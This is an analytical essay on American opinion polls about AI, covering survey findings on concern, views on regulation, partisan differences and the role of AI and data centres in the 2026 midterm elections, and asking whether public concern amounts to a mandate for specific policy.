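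If Pew had made the 37 percent with mixed feelings choose a side and all of them had chosen excitement, concern would still have led by 52 to 46. The same calculation gives concern a lead in every survey since 2023, though only by two points in 2024 and 2025. In December 2022, it would have put excitement ahead by 61 to 38. Before 2023, then, anyone who said that Americans were mostly worried about AI was guessing which way people with mixed feelings leaned.

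### Whether knowing more changes the answer

In 2024 Pew asked the concerned-versus-excited question of people who certainly know what AI is. Its researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences held in 2023 and 2024, looked up email addresses for those living in the United States, and asked them to confirm that their work or research related to AI. The survey of 1,013 experts ran from August to October. Pew did not weight the answers, because no definitive figures exist for the make-up of the profession, and warned that the results represent only the experts who responded.

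Pew Research Center found that 47 percent of these experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 percent of the public that August. Fifteen percent of the experts and 51 percent of the public were more concerned than excited. This difference alone does not show that people would stop worrying if they understood AI better.

But experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. They chose to work on AI, and many make their living from it. When Yam raised this, Wiblin remarked that people who thought AI might harm others might not enter the field. Experts also disagree among themselves, by margins too large for technical knowledge alone to explain. Fifty-three percent of the men were more excited than concerned, compared with 30 percent of the women. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared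 with 39 percent of those in private business.

The public was more alarmed than experts about only some things. Seventy percent of experts and 66 percent of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 percent of each group were highly concerned about bias. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. The public was much more worried about job losses in general and about people losing touch with one another. It's hard to see why presenting papers at AI conferences should make someone a better judge of whether people will lose touch.

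The 2022 test gives a fairer comparison, since everyone who took it was a member of the public. Among people with perfect scores, 31 percent were more concerned than excited and 21 percent were more excited than concerned. Among those with two or fewer right answers, the figures were 42 and 12 percent. People who recognised more uses of AI were less worried, but they still leaned towards concern. If knowledge caused the whole difference and everyone had known enough to get a perfect score, concern would have been 31 percent instead of 38. The true effect may well be smaller, because the high scorers were also richer and better educated.

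Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, drew the opposite conclusion, that people like AI less as they learn more about it. In the Gallup–Bentley poll, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, and more people described themselves as knowledgeable about AI than in 2024. But the two increases may not have come from the same people. Pew's figures also don't fit Wilkins's conclusion. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 15 points between 2023 and 2026, while concern was 52 percent in both years.

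### Optimists who want regulation

The objection that people know too little about AI matters most for policy if their lack of knowledge makes them afraid and their fear makes them want regulation. The experts' answers don't fit that theory well. Experts were far more excited about AI than the public, but they too worried more that government regulation would be too lax than that it would be excessive. They were also about as likely as the public to want more control over AI in their own lives (57 percent of experts and 55 percent of the public).

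The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found something similar among the public. It surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, mostly online, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Unlike Pew, it let people say that the government had done "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Twenty-six percent chose that answer, 65 percent said "too little" and 8 percent said "too much".

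Pessimists were the most likely to say there was too little regulation, at 83 percent of those who expected a very negative impact. But 57 percent of those who expected equal good and harm said the same, as did 43 percent of those who expected a very positive impact. Almost all the rest of that last group (53 percent) thought the amount was about right. The group had only about 90 people, so its figures could easily be off by ten points or more, but they give no sign that enthusiasts think the government has gone too far.

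People who use AI can't hold very different views. In the same survey, 67 percent had used it at least a few times in the past month. Since 65 percent of all respondents said "too little", nearly half of the users must have said so even if all the others did.

Some senators think the public needs to know more. A bill from Todd Young, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, would require the Secretary of Commerce to run a public campaign about AI's benefits, risks and presence in daily life, including advice on how to spot deepfakes. *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*, the announcement on Senator Mark Kelly's website, links awareness with trust. Pew's 2022 test suggests that such a campaign might make people slightly less worried, but the experts' answers suggest that it would not make them want less regulation.

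Lack of knowledge is a more serious problem when the questions are about particular policies. People need very little information to say whether AI worries them, but much more to choose between licences for AI developers and stricter liability for harm, or between federal and state rules. The University of Maryland (2025) designed a survey for such questions. It takes about 20 minutes and gives respondents background information and arguments for and against each policy before they answer. It can't replace Pew's surveys, because it measures what people think after a briefing that most voters will never have, but it is a better guide to what voters would accept once they understood the choice.

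## Why concern is not yet a mandate for a policy

Even if every respondent understood AI perfectly, Pew's 52 percent could not tell Congress which bill to pass. A policy mandate is the claim that the public has authorised or demanded a particular course of government action. To find one in the concerned-versus-excited question, someone campaigning for an AI law has to assume that:

- people are worried about the thing the law deals with
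- their worry makes them want regulation
- they want this kind of regulation and would put up with its costs
- they trust whoever would enforce it
- they care enough about it to let it affect their vote

The assumption that people who worry about AI want it regulated is better supported than the others. Answers to Pew's question about too little and too much regulation support it, and so do later polls, although the Annenberg survey showed that many people who like AI also want regulation. Navigator Research found the same in October 2026, when 62 percent of frequent AI users and 57 percent of people who love the technology wanted more regulation.

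### What people are worried about

Pew has asked people to explain their feelings about AI in their own words. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* covers the 2021 answers, in which people who were mainly concerned most often mentioned job losses, followed by surveillance and hacking. In the 2025 answers that Yam discussed with Wiblin, the erosion of human abilities and relationships came first. Pew had changed both the question and the group answering it, so the difference doesn't show that people stopped worrying about their jobs. But the range of fears shows that a worried public might want many different laws. Help for displaced workers would address one of these fears and limits on AI in schools another, and neither would do much to stop an AI system escaping human control.

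In 2025, 17 percent of the adults who saw high risks mentioned loss of control. The share of all adults is smaller, because Pew asked only that group. The concerned-versus-excited question can't show how many adults worry about loss of control, since it is about the use of AI "in daily life" and people with mild unease give the same answer as people who fear catastrophe.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked directly about catastrophe: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Seventy-three percent were concerned, 38 percent very and 35 percent somewhat. Roser concluded that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is fair if "risk" includes small risks. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably be concerned, and the words "could potentially" cover a chance that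 small.

The share drops sharply when a pollster asks how likely extinction is. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, and 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Different samples and dates may explain part of the gap from Quinnipiac's result, but most of it probably comes from the difference between being concerned about something and expecting it.

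The Quinnipiac result is still important because it shows, as the Pew series could not, that most voters wouldn't dismiss a politician who talks about AI and human survival as a crank. It doesn't show that survival is people's main worry about AI. In Navigator's October poll, 44 percent put "safety and security" among their top two concerns about AI, ahead of the economy and society at 35 percent each. But that category combined threats to humanity with cyberattacks and scams, and many of the 44 percent may have been thinking of scams.

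### How far the parties agree

In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were mainly concerned about AI. The claim that the parties agree about AI was strongest then, but they were moving in opposite directions and happened to be level when Pew asked. Concern among Republicans had fallen nine points from 59 percent in 2023, while concern among Democrats had risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and about half in 2025.

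The two parties have since moved apart again. In June 2026, as Roser noted, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI. Sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide in a survey of nearly 3,500 people.

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 probably explains some of this, since he has pushed for rapid AI development. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an Axios Harris poll in which 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The parties viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, but by 2026 hardly any Democrats viewed them favourably. Trump can't be the whole explanation, though, because Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Joe Biden was president.

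A legislator can still truthfully say that about half the voters in each party are mainly worried about AI and only around one in ten are mainly excited. But the claim that the parties are *equally* concerned, which the Center for Humane Technology took from Pew for its legislative guide, is out of date. The gap is even wider on questions about how strongly people feel. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September 2026 Economist/YouGov poll. In an October AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

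AP-NORC also asked what the government should try to achieve. Most people in both parties thought it highly important to protect workers and keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition with China as highly important, while Democrats were more likely to give that rating to limiting environmental harm. So the parties agree on some broad aims, but they may disagree about a bill that would slow the industry down while China keeps developing AI.

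### Which rules, and at what cost

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also said that growing the economy was highly important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Laws usually make people give something up, but respondents rated each aim separately, so their answers don't show which aim they would sacrifice for another.

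The highest percentage cited in this debate has the same weakness. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote on X that 97 percent of Americans thought AI safety should be regulated, and BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* (2026) attributed his numbers to surveys by Semafor and Gallup. The 97 percent appears to come from a 2025 survey Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, in which nearly all respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules.

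Agreement that broad is plausible, but people can agree without accepting any trade-off. The 97 percent must include people who want voluntary standards, a few rules about children's chatbots, or a shutdown of the industry. Sanders's own proposal was far more specific. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, the large computing facilities that run AI models. Two Democratic senators criticised it: John Fetterman called the moratorium "China First" and Mark Warner called the bill "idiocy". Both could still have told Gallup, without contradicting themselves, that AI safety needs rules.

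BeInCrypto's article also cites a Politico poll in which nearly two thirds supported either strict regulation or broader guidelines for the industry. That majority is about 30 points lower than Sanders's figure, and it still combines support for two different policies.

The Argument's poll tested support for specific policies. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, though not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two that already use AI most. They would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the harm people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that support for a basic income would depend on what respondents thought it meant, since paying everyone $15,000 is a very different policy from paying everyone $50,000. Someone who supports the idea without being told the amount hasn't yet considered the cost.

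### Who should do the regulating

In February 2026, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues give the results by party, together with those for a similar question about companies:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
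| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

National doubt about government rose by only five points, but the parties swapped places, with Democrats becoming 20 points more doubtful and Republicans nine points less so. Biden was president throughout 2024 and Trump in February 2026, so many people were probably judging the current administration rather than what a government can do in principle. A Pew survey from March 2025, two months into Trump's term, fits this reading. In it, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

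People who tell Pew they have little confidence in the government may want different AI policies. One person may think officials are too friendly with AI companies and want stricter laws that leave officials less discretion. Another may think officials don't understand the technology and want independent experts to inspect it. A third may expect the government to write any rules badly and prefer that it write none.

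Navigator, a progressive polling group, asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Forty-eight percent chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33 percent a new federal agency, 21 percent AI companies and 21 percent an international organisation. Seventeen percent trusted none of them. In the same poll, 66 percent wanted more regulation. If that figure and Pew's 67 percent are both about right, at least a third of Americans both want more regulation and doubt that the government can regulate well, because two groups that large must overlap by at least that much.

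It would be a mistake to count the 67 percent as opponents of regulation, or to assume that the 66 percent would support any particular bill. Independent experts have no power over a company unless Congress and the president enact a law that gives it to them. A bill that gave a cabinet department wide discretion over AI might lose the support of many people who want more regulation in general.

Americans also disagree about which level of government should act. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 52 percent thought the federal government should take the lead over the states, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Opinion is so closely divided that neither side in the dispute over state AI laws has much of a claim to speak for the public.

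### Whether AI decides votes

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, above all when they vote. Politicians can safely ignore a majority that doesn't care very much, and for most of 2026 few Americans put AI near the top of their list. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters for the two biggest issues facing the country. In July, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported which one issue registered voters most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Navigator asked in October for the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in spring 2026 to guess the three issues that would matter most to voters.

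| Survey (2026) | What respondents named | AI (%) | Leading answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punchbowl News, spring | Voters' top three issues, as guessed by staff | 6, including data centres | Inflation and cost of living: 93 |
| Echelon Insights, June | Two biggest issues | 4 | Cost of living: 46 |
| Pew, July | One issue, in their own words | Under 4 | Economy: 29 |
| Navigator, October | Five priorities | 21 | Inflation and cost of living: 61 |

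Navigator's figure is the highest partly because people could name five issues, and AI might have been the fifth. But the share choosing AI in its polls also rose sharply, from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August and 16 percent in September. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the election.

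Fear of extinction seems to make little difference to whether voters treat AI as a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, including 25 percent who did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent who did, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, 6 percent ranked AI that high.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first real test of whether concern about AI would sway votes. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI ranked last in his post-election poll on what drove people's votes, at 1 percent.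 The privacy group EPIC carried the headline *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026). The 1 percent and 56 percent figures needn't conflict, since voters can cite AI as one consideration among many and still base their vote on the price of groceries.

Campaigners for regulation saw the election differently. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran paid messages about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. The group, which campaigns against the large technology companies, had found only two adverts that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It argued that campaigns test messages carefully before spending money on them, so more than 130 campaigns can't have been wrong about the appeal of this one.

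This is decent evidence that the message was popular, but weaker evidence that AI was what made it popular. Tech Oversight itself says the most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* likewise found candidates combining data centres, electricity bills and affordability in one message.

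The 2026 midterm results don't settle the matter either. Democrats won control of Congress, which Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credited to anger over data centres. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums, lost their races, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and is unrelated to the polling firm of the same name, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But it was a bad year for Republicans generally. A month before the vote, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, put Trump's approval at 30 percent and Democrats eight points ahead. To blame the losses on AI money, one would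 need to show that these candidates did worse than similar Republicans without that backing.

Mills reported that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those voters were deciding on a definite proposal in a place they knew, so the results are clear mandates, but they are mandates about land use. People who feared AI could vote the same way as people who feared a higher electricity bill. Pew's October survey suggests that such votes would have gone much the same way elsewhere, since 61 percent of registered voters disliked officials who supported data centres in their area and 8 percent liked them.

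Another result from Buchanan's poll helps the campaigners. When he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. AI may have decided few votes, but going after AI companies would apparently have been popular. It is less clear which party would benefit. In July, 51 percent of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the highest share among the twelve issues listed.

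### Winning the public over, or doing what it wants

People who want faster AI development also cite Pew. *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*, a Reason article reposted by Libertarian Guide, cited Pew's finding that only 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next two decades. It treated this lack of optimism as a threat to the technology and compared AI with nuclear power, which it said public fear had thwarted in the 1970s despite its promise. It recommended that AI companies win the public over by building things that help ordinary people.

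Sanders and the Reason article accept the same picture of public opinion but disagree about whether the public is right, and Pew's figures can't show which of them is correct. Changing people's minds by giving them something useful is a reasonable response to the polls if AI is as beneficial as the article expects, but a bad one if Sanders is right about the dangers.

Supporters of regulation can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that voters rarely choose statutes and instead elect people to do so. It would be odd to forbid Congress to act on AI until most Americans had a view on licensing or liability. On this view, public opinion can legitimately set a direction and leave the details, including the awkward trade-offs, to legislators who will answer for them at the next election. This is correct but incomplete, because a senator who relies on the general wish for more rules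 still has to defend the particular rule on its merits.

It is harder to establish whether public opinion moves AI policy. ITIF's *How Americans Feel About AI* (2025) said that public opinion was playing a growing role in how policymakers respond to AI, but gave no example. The local ballot measures are the clearest case, because voters made the policy themselves. National politicians at least changed what they talked about. In the spring, hardly any senior congressional staff expected AI to matter much to voters, but by November candidates were spending millions on adverts about it.

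Public opinion could also start to matter quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compared AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular but gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that voters would not care about AI in the same way without a crisis. Tech Oversight thinks the Democrats already have a mandate and that a return to business as usual would betray their campaign promises, but how many Democrats agree will become clear only in the new Congress.
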